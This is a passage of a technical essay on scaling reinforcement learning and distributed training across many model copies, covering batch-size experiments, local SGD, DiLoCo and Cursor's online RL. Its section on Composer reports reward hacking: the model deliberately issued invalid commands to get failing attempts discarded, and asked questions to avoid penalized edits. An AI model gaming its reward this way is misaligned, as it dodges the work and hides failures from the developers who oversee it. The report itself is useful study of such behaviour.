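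The new method adds a penalty that keeps the followers near the leader, and a bonus for followers whose behaviour is easy to tell apart. The effective sample size rose to between 76% and 94%, depending on the strength of the penalty. On many tasks the method matched SAPG's final performance with about half the experience, though on two of the six hand tasks there was no significant difference. A high effective sample size can't be the only goal, because followers identical to the leader would score 100% and bring back the original problem.

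Such results are also fragile. On a task with two robot arms, Singla and colleagues reported 28.6 successes for SAPG, but Shitanda and colleagues got only 5.1 with slightly different settings.

### A million environments

Standard PPO can also saturate because of its settings. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, treat each round of PPO, including both gathering experience and training on it, as one large step of noisy gradient descent. If the policy moves too far per round for the amount of noise in the experience, it bounces around a good solution without reaching it, much as it would at the noise floor in the bowl-shaped loss.

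To test this, they trained a policy to control 512 different simulated robot bodies until it stopped improving, then limited how much the policy could change in each round of training. It started learning again at once and reached the level of a policy trained under the tighter limit from the start. When they loosened the limit, performance fell back. The network could still learn, so the plateau came from the size of the policy changes.

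More environments reduce the noise in each round and make the policy change less. Many developers enlarge the batch for each gradient step when they add environments, as Singla and colleagues did for their standard PPO runs. On a difficult robot task, Beukman and colleagues got better results by keeping that batch the same and taking more gradient steps per round. They then ran more than a million environments in Kinetix, a simulated two-dimensional world with many different physical tasks. Runs with ordinary settings stopped improving after less than 10 billion time steps, while this run was still improving at a trillion, or about a million per environment.

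This shows that experience from a million simultaneous learners can be useful. The program kept the amount of experience per step the same instead of averaging it all into one step, so a hundred times more environments meant a hundred times more steps in every round, one after another. This produced a better final policy, but the experiment does not show how much sooner a million copies could reach a given level of skill.

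## Reinforcement learning of language models

Language models learn from practice tasks much as the game-playing agents did. The model writes a solution, a program scores it, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. One attempt can run to thousands of tokens and receive only a pass or fail, so its gradient is very noisy and averaging over many attempts should help. On mathematics problems, batches of up to about 8,000 attempts have required little extra experience, and the critical batch size, by the original definition, was probably around 30,000 attempts. Longer tasks seem to need larger batches, but the only direct measurements of how the noise grows with task length come from simulated robots.

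### GRPO and PPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt each problem several times, often 8 or 16, and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely, in proportion to the attempt's advantage. A group whose attempts all succeed or all fail contributes nothing to the update.

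PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, uses a critic instead of a group of attempts. For language models, the critic is usually a second language model that reads an unfinished solution and predicts its reward. The critic takes extra computation but lets PPO learn from a single attempt per problem. Many versions of GRPO also use PPO's clip, which limits how far one batch can move the model.

Pass-or-fail rewards carry less information than worked answers. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) concludes that, at the same batch size, the gradient has a much lower signal-to-noise ratio in reinforcement learning than in training on correct answers.

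### Batches of up to 32,768 attempts

The most direct test is *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, which Ziniu Li and colleagues at Tencent published in August 2026. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on 4,853 mathematics problems using GRPO, with eight attempts per problem and one update per batch. They tested the model on problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

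Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of attempts and found that runs with batches of 512 to 8,192 attempts followed roughly the same learning curve. They call this batch-size invariance. Runs with batches of 16,384 and 32,768 attempts fell behind. The table gives the number of updates each run took to reach 77% accuracy. These counts are coarse because the researchers tested the model only at intervals.

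| Attempts per update | Updates | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 |

These runs all used the same hardware, so larger batches reduced the number of updates much more than they reduced training time. The run with 8,192 attempts per batch made an eighth as many updates as the run with 1,024, but it still took 8.4 hours, compared with 11.9. A collective of copies brings its own hardware, so the number of updates matters more for it.

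Invariance depends on raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, B. When noise dominates, the typical gradient size that Adam divides by shrinks as 1/√B, so the part of each step that follows the true gradient grows with the learning rate times √B. If the learning rate also grows with √B, each step moves B times as far along the true gradient. There are 1/B as many steps per attempt, so progress per attempt stays the same.

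With a fixed learning rate, doubling the batch size should therefore require about 41% more attempts. When Li and colleagues doubled it from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the run needed 67% more, though their tests were spaced widely enough that the true figure could be as low as 50%. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for setting the learning rate at a batch size of 8,192 attempts. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size led to faster learning than keeping it constant, and avoided the instability caused by raising it in proportion to the batch size.

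The gradient lengths support the explanation that noise dominated. If a batch gradient is nearly all noise, its length should fall as 1/√B, which is a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. Li and colleagues measured a slope of −0.47 for batches of 512 to 8,192 attempts. From 16,384 to 32,768 attempts, the length fell only to 0.82 of its previous value, instead of the 0.71 expected from noise alone, so by then the true gradient, which averaging does not shrink, made up a significant part of the batch gradient.

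### The end of invariance is not the critical batch size

Invariance ends at the batch size where extra attempts start to go to waste. The critical batch size, as originally defined, is larger. Between the two, larger batches waste some experience but still save many updates.

The step counts in the table allow an estimate of the second limit. The curve S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B) passes through the counts at 8,192 and 32,768 attempts if the critical batch size is about 33,000 attempts and the minimum is 3 updates. With those values, the curve gives 195 updates for a batch of 512, close to the 200 in the table, and 9 for a batch of 16,384, compared with the 12 that the run took.

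The gradient lengths give nearly the same answer. McCandlish and colleagues' formula for estimating the noise scale from these lengths gives about 30,000 attempts for a fall to 0.82 on the last doubling. That value also predicts a slope of −0.46 at the smaller sizes, close to what Li and colleagues measured. The agreement between these two rough methods is encouraging, though both rely on the same runs.

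The minimum of 3 updates is extrapolated from a short run, and it is for a modest improvement in an already extensively trained model. A batch of 32,768 attempts already included 4,096 of the 4,853 available problems, so a larger batch would mostly have repeated the same ones. The experiment therefore can't show what a million attempts at a million different problems would do.

The same calculation fails for PPO. Li and colleagues trained a different model on 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic, with one attempt per problem. Batches of 256 to 2,048 attempts gave matching results, and batches of 4,096 did not. On a log-log plot, the gradient length fell with a slope of −0.47 up to 2,048 attempts. The last doubling reduced it only to 0.905 of its previous value. The formula would need a noise scale of about 1,200 attempts to explain that small drop, but then the earlier slope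 should have been about −0.3. Averaging over more attempts stopped helping more suddenly than the theory predicts, and the cause is unclear.

### A smaller limit with several updates per batch

Li and colleagues made one update per batch. Developers often split a batch into parts and make several updates, because generating the attempts takes most of the compute. From the second update on, the model differs from the version that generated the attempts.

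*Two Clocks* (October 2026) covers this case with experiments on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, using the square-root rule. With eight updates per batch, the penalty for large batches was higher and depended on the learning rate. At the lowest learning rate, increasing the batch from 512 to 4,096 attempts multiplied the attempts needed to reach 15% accuracy by 1.4, and the estimated critical batch was about 9,000 attempts. At a learning rate ten times higher, the multiplier was 2.3 and the estimated critical batch was about 2,000 attempts.

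The likely cause is curvature. The square-root rule keeps the total distance moved per attempt the same, but a larger batch covers it in fewer and longer steps, and long steps overshoot more. To a first approximation, the number of attempts needed is

attempts = minimum × (1 + B/B*)

where B* falls as the learning rate rises. The noise scale in these experiments was far higher than B*, at roughly 60,000 attempts. So B* is a limit of the rule for setting the learning rate, and better tuning at each batch size might raise it.

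Even with one update per batch, the larger batch in *Two Clocks* needed 20% to 45% more attempts. The table from Li and colleagues has the same pattern. Their run with 512 attempts per batch reached the target in 102,000 attempts, and their run with 4,096 needed 123,000, or 20% more. They counted these curves as matching because they lay close together, so their conclusion seems to contradict *Two Clocks*.

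The extra attempts matter less to a collective with spare experience, because an eightfold batch that needs 2.3 times the attempts still takes about 3.4 times fewer rounds of practice. But the saving can be much smaller. For a general-purpose model of the same size, an eightfold batch needed 6.2 times the attempts, so it saved few rounds.

In the same experiments, training without the clip collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 attempts whether the batch was 512 or 4,096. This took 648 updates with the smaller batch and 56 to 80 with the larger one. Restoring the clip delayed collapse about twofold for the small batch and fourfold for the large one. If collapse depends on accumulated experience in this way, copies that gather experience faster will reach it sooner, leaving an operator less time to notice trouble.

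### Many attempts at few problems

A million attempts could be one attempt at each of a million problems, or a thousand attempts at each of a thousand. With P problems and G attempts at each, the noise has two parts:

variance of the batch gradient = V_problems / P + V_attempts / (P × G)

V_problems measures how much the average gradient differs from one problem to another, and V_attempts measures how much the gradient differs between attempts at the same problem. Adding attempts reduces only the variance that comes from V_attempts. If all the copies work on the same hundred problems, the variance never falls below V_problems/100, just as an error that the copies share limits how far the variance can fall.

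*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) confirms the prediction. For the same total number of attempts, the gradient was noisier with eight attempts per problem than with one attempt at each of eight times as many problems. The difference was larger when the problems came from several subjects.

But Li and colleagues found that only the total number of attempts mattered. Eight attempts at each of 256 problems gave about the same learning curve and gradient length as 16 attempts at each of 128. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues saw little difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), though they expected clearer effects in batches of more than 2,000. These results fit the formula if attempts at the same problem vary so much that the second part dominates. They don't show that the first part stays small in a batch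 of a million attempts.

Repeated attempts at a problem can also be useful because a group of attempts that all fail contributes nothing to a GRPO update. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. With 128 attempts that falls to 28%, and with 512 to less than 1%. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of attempts between problems, repeated attempts and updates. On problems the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the total number of attempts and levelled off at 512, and 2,048 was no better. They trained on 32 problems per update, so 512 attempts per problem made a batch of about 16,000.

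On hard problems, which the model solved at most one time in sixteen, fewer attempts per problem gave better average results. More attempts helped the model solve a wider range of problems at least once, but left less of the budget for updates. Cheng and colleagues conclude that parallel and sequential work "are not interchangeable". This trade-off would matter less to a collective with attempts to spare, but it would still need enough different problems. When Cheng and colleagues cut the pool from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts per problem fell from 512 to 256 because the model overfitted.

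### Do longer tasks need larger batches?

A copy working on a real project may take thousands of actions before anyone judges the result. In a 2026 study at Scale AI, Wei and colleagues examined how the length of a task affects the noise in the gradient. They carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

They measure how well a batch gradient points the right way by its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

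expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν is the noise scale and B is the batch size, both in attempts. The ceiling c is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach, which is 1 for an unbiased method and lower for one that relies on an imperfect critic. With c = 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, the cosine is 0.45 for a batch of 1,000 attempts, 0.71 for 4,000 and 0.97 for 64,000. Squaring the formula gives the progress formula for plain gradient descent. For steps of a fixed length, progress is proportional to the cosine itself, so a batch equal to the noise scale gives 71% of the maximum progress instead of 50%.

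The formula explains why a critic helps most when experience is scarce. Suppose a critic cuts the noise scale from 4,000 to 1,000 but lowers the ceiling on the cosine to 0.9. At 1,000 attempts, the method with the critic has a cosine of 0.64, which is higher than without it. At 64,000 attempts, it has a cosine of 0.89, which is lower than without it. The two methods are equal at about 12,000 attempts. Wei and colleagues checked the formula on simulated robots, using about two million attempts to estimate each true gradient. The formula's typical error was 0.003 for a simulated runner and 0.015 for a pendulum.

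Their rule that the noise scale grows at most in proportion to task length follows from the gradient of one attempt, which is the reward times a sum of H terms, one for each action. Each term averages zero given what came before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their squared lengths simply add up. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and no term has an average squared length above C, then

variance of one attempt's gradient ≤ C × H

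noise scale ≤ C × H / |G|² − 1

If rewards add up over the attempt instead of arriving once at the end, the bound on the variance grows with the cube of the attempt's length.

An upper bound does not show that the noise scale must grow in proportion to task length. Wei and colleagues say so themselves, and their measurements of GRPO on simulated robots do not follow a straight line:

| Actions per attempt | Noise scale, pendulum (attempts) | Noise scale, runner (attempts) |
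|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

When task length increased fivefold, from 5 to 25 actions, the noise scale rose 34-fold for the pendulum and 14-fold for the runner. When length increased another eightfold, from 25 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose only 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold. One reason is that the true gradient grew with task length, which offset some of the extra noise. The runner's variance also reached only about 2% of the bound. The pendulum figures come from runs with different batch sizes, so they are not exactly comparable across lengths.

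The runner's noise scale was 4 to 11 times the pendulum's at every length. The runner has more joints to control, so a task's complexity may matter as much as its length. For a project a thousand times longer than a mathematics problem, the useful batch could be a thousand times larger or only a few times larger. Six measurements on two simulated robots are too few to tell which.

### Agents that use tools

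Wei and colleagues also trained a language model with 4 billion weights to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each attempt could take up to 64 turns and averaged about 26 to 30, and hidden tests decided the reward. Every run took 200 updates, so the differences below show the effect of making more attempts per update. The scores are average percentages on two benchmarks of such tasks, and the model scored 18.0 before training.

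| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, more reliance on critic | PPO, less reliance on critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On the longer terminal tasks, GRPO was still improving at 2,048 attempts per update, and the last fourfold increase in attempts helped more than the one before. On short mathematics problems, its average score stopped rising at 1,024 attempts (48.3%, against 48.1% at 4,096). This suggests that longer tasks can use larger batches, but the tasks also differed in subject and starting model, and each terminal run was done only once. Adding a critic removed much of the benefit of extra copies. PPO, which uses a critic, matched GRPO's results at 512 attempts per update with only 128, using about a quarter of the computation.

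Two studies of agents found less benefit from larger batches. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), a model learned to use websites with batches of 32 or 128 attempts. The run with the smaller batch updated the model four times as often and reached a reward of 0.38 several hours earlier, but both runs were at about 0.40 after 10 hours. Both used the same learning rate, which usually makes large batches look worse. In *AgentJet* (2026), an automated search found no gain from batches above 16 for a mathematics agent, and concluded that longer answers were a better use of computation. Each run in that search had at most 60 updates. Neither study looked for the largest useful batch, so they provide little evidence about what thousands of copies could add.

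Long tasks also make experience stale, and stale experience hurt the Dota agents. The terminal agents trained on attempts up to four model versions old, and the recipe of Khatri and colleagues allows eight. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) notes that for agents that write software, generation, tool use and training have to overlap to keep the hardware busy, so the system's speed now affects how old the experience is.

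### Small batches first, larger ones later

Several of these studies found that small batches learn faster at first but large batches reach higher final performance. Khatri and colleagues saw the same pattern, and their runs with small batches also stopped improving on separate test problems while still improving on problems like those in training. For their largest mathematics run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, they used batches of 2,048 problems, which made training more stable.

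Jongchan Park of Hyundai used this pattern to adjust the batch size during training in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*. Every 50 updates, the program compares the current policy with an older one and calculates the fraction of situations in which the preferred action has changed. It uses a small batch when this fraction is high and a larger one as the fraction falls. In the main experiments, the batch grows from 2,048 time steps to 8,192.

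Park tested this on Atari games, with three runs per setting. The growing batch beat all three fixed batch sizes in seven of ten games, though often by less than the uncertainty in the scores. It also beat a schedule based on the gradient noise scale in seven games. The gains were larger for bigger networks. With two networks that had 10 and 20 extra layers, a batch that grew from 2,048 to 16,384 time steps beat fixed batches of 4,096 and 16,384 in eight of ten games. The method also improved PPO on four simulated robots.

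Park did not test language models and names them as future work. The batch grew because each game ran for longer between updates, while the number of parallel games stayed at 128. A developer with more copies than it can use early in training would instead have to start with a few copies and add the rest as the policy settles. The closest test on a language model is in *Two Clocks*, where training started with small batches and switched to large ones before the point of collapse. This did nearly as well as training with the best fixed batch size, and three quarters of the attempts were generated in large batches.

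## Learners that train separately and merge their updates

In most of the training described so far, the copies pool their gradients after every step. That works inside a data centre, but a million copies in different places would spend much of their time waiting for one another. Each copy could instead take many steps on its own experience before an operator merges the results. This needs far less communication and fits many steps into one update interval, but it does little to reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence, so a form of the critical batch size still applies.

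### Many private steps, one merge

Suppose that M copies each take K steps between merges. One round goes like this:

1. The operator sends the shared weights to every copy.
2. Each copy takes K steps on its own experience, and its weights drift away from the others'.
3. Each copy reports its change, which is its new weights minus the shared weights it started from.
4. The operator averages the M changes.
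5. The operator multiplies the average by an outer learning rate, adds it to the shared weights and starts the next round.

With plain gradient descent, one step per round and an outer learning rate of 1, this is ordinary data parallelism. When copies take more steps per round, researchers call it local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, or gradient descent on random batches). Federated averaging is a version for phones and similar devices, in which only some devices take part in each round and those with more data get more weight. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a 2023 method for language models, trains each copy with AdamW and applies momentum when merging their updates.

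On a bowl-shaped loss, private steps are as good as shared ones. In the noisy quadratic model, each step multiplies a copy's weight by 1 − εh and adds a random error. The multiplier is the same for every copy, so averaging over the M copies gives

new average θ = (1 − εh) × old average θ + average of M random errors

One model would take exactly this step with a batch M times as large, even though the copies have not communicated. Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020) proved a general version for quadratic losses and a broad family of algorithms in *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*. If M copies take K steps in each of R rounds, their average has the same guarantee as one model taking K × R steps with 1/M of the gradient variance.

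So on such a loss, the critical batch size limits how far larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but the copies can merge much less often than once per step. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow direction, training took 133 steps even with an unlimited batch. A million copies that merged every 30 steps would still need 133 steps each, but only five merges.

The curvature of a real network's loss changes from place to place, so the average of gradients computed at M different points is no longer the gradient at the average point, and the mismatch grows as the copies drift apart. The fair comparison for local SGD is with copies that compute all K gradients at the shared weights and average the M × K gradients into one big step. Woodworth and colleagues constructed convex losses on which local SGD does worse than this large-batch method. On some losses it does worse even than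 copies that compute one gradient per round and then sit idle.

Splitting a batch among copies can also add noise. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) analyses a linear model trained by several workers that train separately and merge their updates. If every worker has its own batch, adding workers always helps, because it divides the noise by the number of workers. If they split a fixed batch, adding workers increases the noise, because each takes noisier steps. Dividing the workers' learning rate by the square root of their number, and multiplying the outer learning rate by the same factor, removes much of the extra noise. This correction breaks down when there are many workers or the learning rate is high.

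### What local steps can guarantee

The best-known theory of this setting concerns intermittent communication, where M copies can exchange information only R times and each computes K gradients in between. Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2021), in *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication*, compared two simple strategies, both using an accelerated form of gradient descent. Apart from constant factors, the remaining error is at most

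one pooled step per round: h/R² + s/√(M × K × R)

one copy working alone: h/(K² × R²) + s/√(K × R)

Here h grows with the curvature of the loss and the distance to the best weights, and s grows with the gradient noise and the same distance. Pooling reduces the noise by using every copy's gradients but takes only R steps, while a lone copy takes K × R steps using only its own gradients.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the better of these two guarantees for every convex loss, except by a factor that grows slowly with the number of copies. A scheme that merges local steps from all the copies may still do better on particular problems.

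The table gives the error limits, in millionths, for a million copies that compute 100 gradients in each of 100 rounds, with h = 1. The last column shows the limit that accelerated local steps with merging would guarantee if the loss were exactly bowl-shaped.

| Noise (s) | One pooled step per round | One copy alone | Local steps, bowl-shaped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 0.02 |

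On the noisy problem, pooling a million copies gives a limit about 90 times lower than the limit for one copy. Even infinitely many copies would only lower it from 110 to 100, because the rest depends on the number of rounds. On the nearly noiseless problem, the single copy has the lower limit, because it takes 10,000 steps while the collective takes 100.

Like Lan's bound, these results are worst cases for convex losses. Woodworth and colleagues point out that methods with local steps beat their "optimal" strategies on particular problems. They suggest this could happen because the loss is close to quadratic, or because the algorithm uses the same example more than once or measures curvature as well as slope. Copies could save and reuse their experience, though the Dota agents learned more slowly when they did. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) adds that local SGD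 is never worse than one copy working alone.

### Copies with different experience

All of this assumes that every copy draws its experience from the same source. Copies doing different jobs draw on different sources, and merging their updates can then converge to the wrong solution.

In a simple example, two copies train a model with a single weight, x. One copy's loss is 5x², which is lowest at 0, and the other's is ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their combined loss is lowest at x = 1/11, or about 0.09, because the first copy's loss rises much more steeply away from its minimum. If each copy reaches its own minimum before every merge, the average is 0.5 in every round, and the combined loss there is about three times its minimum. A million copies split evenly between the two losses would get the same answer. Merging more often would bring the result closer to 0.09. *The Limits and Potentials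 of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) proves that on some convex problems of this kind, local SGD can't get arbitrarily close to the best shared weights with a finite number of merges.

The largest body of experiments on copies with different experience comes from federated learning, in which many phones train one shared model without uploading their data. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) at Google simulated this with small networks. They divided handwriting samples by writer, Shakespeare's lines by character, and posts on the programming site Stack Overflow by author, of whom there were 342,477. They also split a set of photographs among 500 simulated devices. They trained for 1,500 rounds and varied how many devices took part in each.

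Learning often sped up a great deal when the number of devices per round rose from 1 to 10. The benefit of adding more usually flattened out somewhere between 10 and 50. Fifty devices were 10% of the total for the photographs but only about 0.015% for Stack Overflow, so the limit did not depend on the share of devices that took part.

The reason for the plateau is not obvious. The devices' changes were almost at right angles to one another, so the length of their average fell with the square root of the number of devices. By the earlier test of comparing lengths before and after averaging, each change should be mostly particular to its device, and adding devices should help. But adding devices helps fully only if the steps also get longer, and Charles and colleagues had tuned their learning rates for 50 devices.

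They then tried several corrections. Raising the outer learning rate with the square root of the number of devices helped on the photographs but reduced the largest groups' accuracy on handwriting and Stack Overflow. Raising it in direct proportion made training collapse beyond 100 devices. Rescaling every averaged change to the same length improved training accuracy on most tasks at most group sizes. The plateau therefore came partly from tuning, and a limit of 50 learners doesn't apply to other settings.

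Large groups also made training prone to sudden collapses, which have no close parallel in ordinary training. A collapse is a round in which training accuracy at least halves. No handwriting run collapsed with 10 devices per round, but 80% did with 800. With more devices, it is more likely that one has data on which the shared model does very badly, which makes that device's change enormous. Limiting the size of each device's change prevented every collapse. Taking more local steps between merges sped up learning at first but eventually caused collapses too, and it hurt accuracy on new data more than adding devices did.

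### Language models trained by separate workers

Since then, researchers have tested the same idea on much larger models, mainly with DiLoCo. Its workers all read random parts of one collection of text, so they avoid the problem of different jobs. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, using 1 to 8 workers that merged every 30 steps. They tuned the learning rates and the batch size for each combination and compared the loss on unseen text with that of data parallelism on the same number of tokens:

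| Weights | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Adding workers raises the loss, but by less in larger models. DiLoCo with one worker does better than ordinary training because of the extra momentum it applies every 30 steps. For the largest model in the table, eight workers ended with a loss 0.025 higher. If the loss falls by about 0.06 each time the amount of text doubles, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of text, the eight workers would need about a third more text to catch up.

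The time between merges mattered little. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Merging after every step gave the worst result. After that, the loss rose slowly as merges became less frequent, and most slowly for the largest models. In their simulation of a model with 671 billion weights, data parallelism needs a connection of 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time, while merging every 300 steps needs 1.7 gigabits per second.

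The total batch that gave the lowest loss grew only as the 0.34 power of the number of workers. The best total batch for eight workers was about twice that for one, so each of the eight got about a quarter as much text per step as a single worker training alone. If this relationship held for a million workers, their best total batch would be only about 110 times that of one worker. That figure doesn't estimate how large a batch a million copies could use, because the fit covers no more than eight workers and the batch with the lowest loss is smaller than the critical batch size. The results do show that training separately doesn't make the useful batch grow in proportion to the number of learners.

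In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 178 million weights on up to 128 workers, merging every 30 steps. The total batch was fixed at about 524,000 tokens per step. When merging, their method, IsoLoCo, keeps the directions of the average change in each weight matrix but moves the weights by the same amount along each direction, much as Muon does at every step. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.881.

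| Workers | Tokens per worker per step | Loss, DiLoCo | Loss, IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,000 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 66,000 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 16,000 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 4,000 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

With 128 workers, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% above that of data parallelism, and IsoLoCo's was 9.7% above. Both gaps are large, given that halving both the model (from 180 to 90 million weights) and its training text raised the loss by only about 7% in the runs of Charles and colleagues. Most of IsoLoCo's advantage came from shrinking a few directions that dominate the average change. *MuLoCo* (2025) introduced the use of Muon for the workers' own steps, which also helps. According to its project page, 16 workers nearly match a single one when the model has 15 billion weights.

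These results may be too pessimistic for a collective of deployed copies. Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed amount of text among more and more workers, until each averaged only two passages per step, whereas each new deployed copy would bring new experience. According to Agarwala's theory, this should help, up to the limit that remains even without noise.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google, describes an experiment closer to that case. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, starting with four workers. For half of the computation, they raised the number of workers to as many as 16, each reading its own text. Training finished in 62% of the original time, and the average score on text benchmarks was 60.7, compared with 60.6 without the extra workers. Ordinary training with equally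 enlarged batches also kept its quality, but it took 80% of the original time because of the communication. So the model could still use the larger total batch, and training the workers separately gave a greater speedup. Sixteen workers are far too few to find the point where adding more stops helping. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), going from 8 workers to 16 already made models slightly worse, whether or not the total batch doubled too.

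Douillard and colleagues also let workers train at different speeds. A central program waits briefly, then merges whatever changes have arrived, giving more weight to workers that have read more text. Eight workers matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, eight separate workers spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. A collective of copies would need something similar, since some copies will always be offline or in the middle of a task.

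Separate training might also preserve the benefits of small batches when text repeats. Min tried several ways to get these benefits in large-batch runs, and only periodic merging showed promise. DiLoCo did better than local SGD but did not consistently lower the loss on new text.

### Products that learn from their users

A few companies already update a model repeatedly from live use, and the clearest accounts come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and runs on every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions.

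In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when its estimate of p is at least 0.25.

The training is on-policy, so each update needs suggestions from the current version of the model. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. About 25 to 33 million requests arrive during each cycle, though Cursor doesn't say how many of them go into an update. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

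Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that a full cycle takes about five hours. In each cycle the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. They say the objective is "noisy and requires large batches to see progress", even with fresh data. In a comparison on live users, the improved model's code stayed in place 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

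Composer also exploited flaws in its reward, and averaging over more users doesn't remove such flaws. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task. Later it began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

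These accounts show that a company can use feedback from users to produce new weights several times a day, and that the new weights improve on the earlier ones. They provide very little information about the critical batch size. Token counts include the code that the model reads, so billions of tokens could come from far fewer separate interactions, and Cursor doesn't report how many gradient steps it takes in each cycle. The five hours also include testing and release. To find the critical batch size, the company would have to train several versions from the same weights on different amounts of feedback per step, as Merrill and colleagues did with text. The live comparison also doesn't separate the effect of live feedback from the effects of other changes, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* credits a later improvement to scaled-up training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods.

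Local steps could in principle shorten the cycle, because a copy that updated itself after each task would learn from its current behaviour without waiting for a release. But feedback from one user is so noisy that each local step would be mostly random. The errors might cancel at the merge, as they do on a bowl-shaped loss, but until then each user would have a slightly different model that had not passed the company's tests.

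Longer tasks will slow the cycle down. Composer's users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and get user feedback only every few hours or less often, though users will then be judging a finished piece of work each time.

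## What a million copies could learn in a day

Nobody has measured how fast a million copies of one model learn together, so the figures below are calculated. They combine Steinhardt's collective of a million copies with limits measured on far smaller systems, and some of those limits are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

A copy working at 500 tokens a minute gets through 720,000 tokens a day, so a million copies get through 720 billion. If the critical batch size is 16.8 million tokens, OLMo's value late in training, the copies fill about 43,000 batches a day, or one every two seconds. Merrill and colleagues used a lenient test, so treating this value as a critical batch size in the original sense is an assumption.

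How much the model gains from those 43,000 batches depends mainly on how many separate steps the operator can take with them, which depends on whether the experience is still useful after the weights have changed.

### Experience that keeps

Text stays useful for training when the model changes, because a page about tax law is the same whichever version of the model reads it. An operator can store the day's text and train on one batch after another, so that each step builds on the one before. A training program can take thousands of these steps on separate machines while the copies keep working, then send every copy the new weights once a day.

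Sending the text to those machines also takes much less communication than pooling weight changes as Hinton describes. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token takes 18 bits, so a copy's text for one day comes to about 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes. Hinton's figure for one exchange of weight changes was on the order of a trillion bits per copy, nearly 80,000 times as much.

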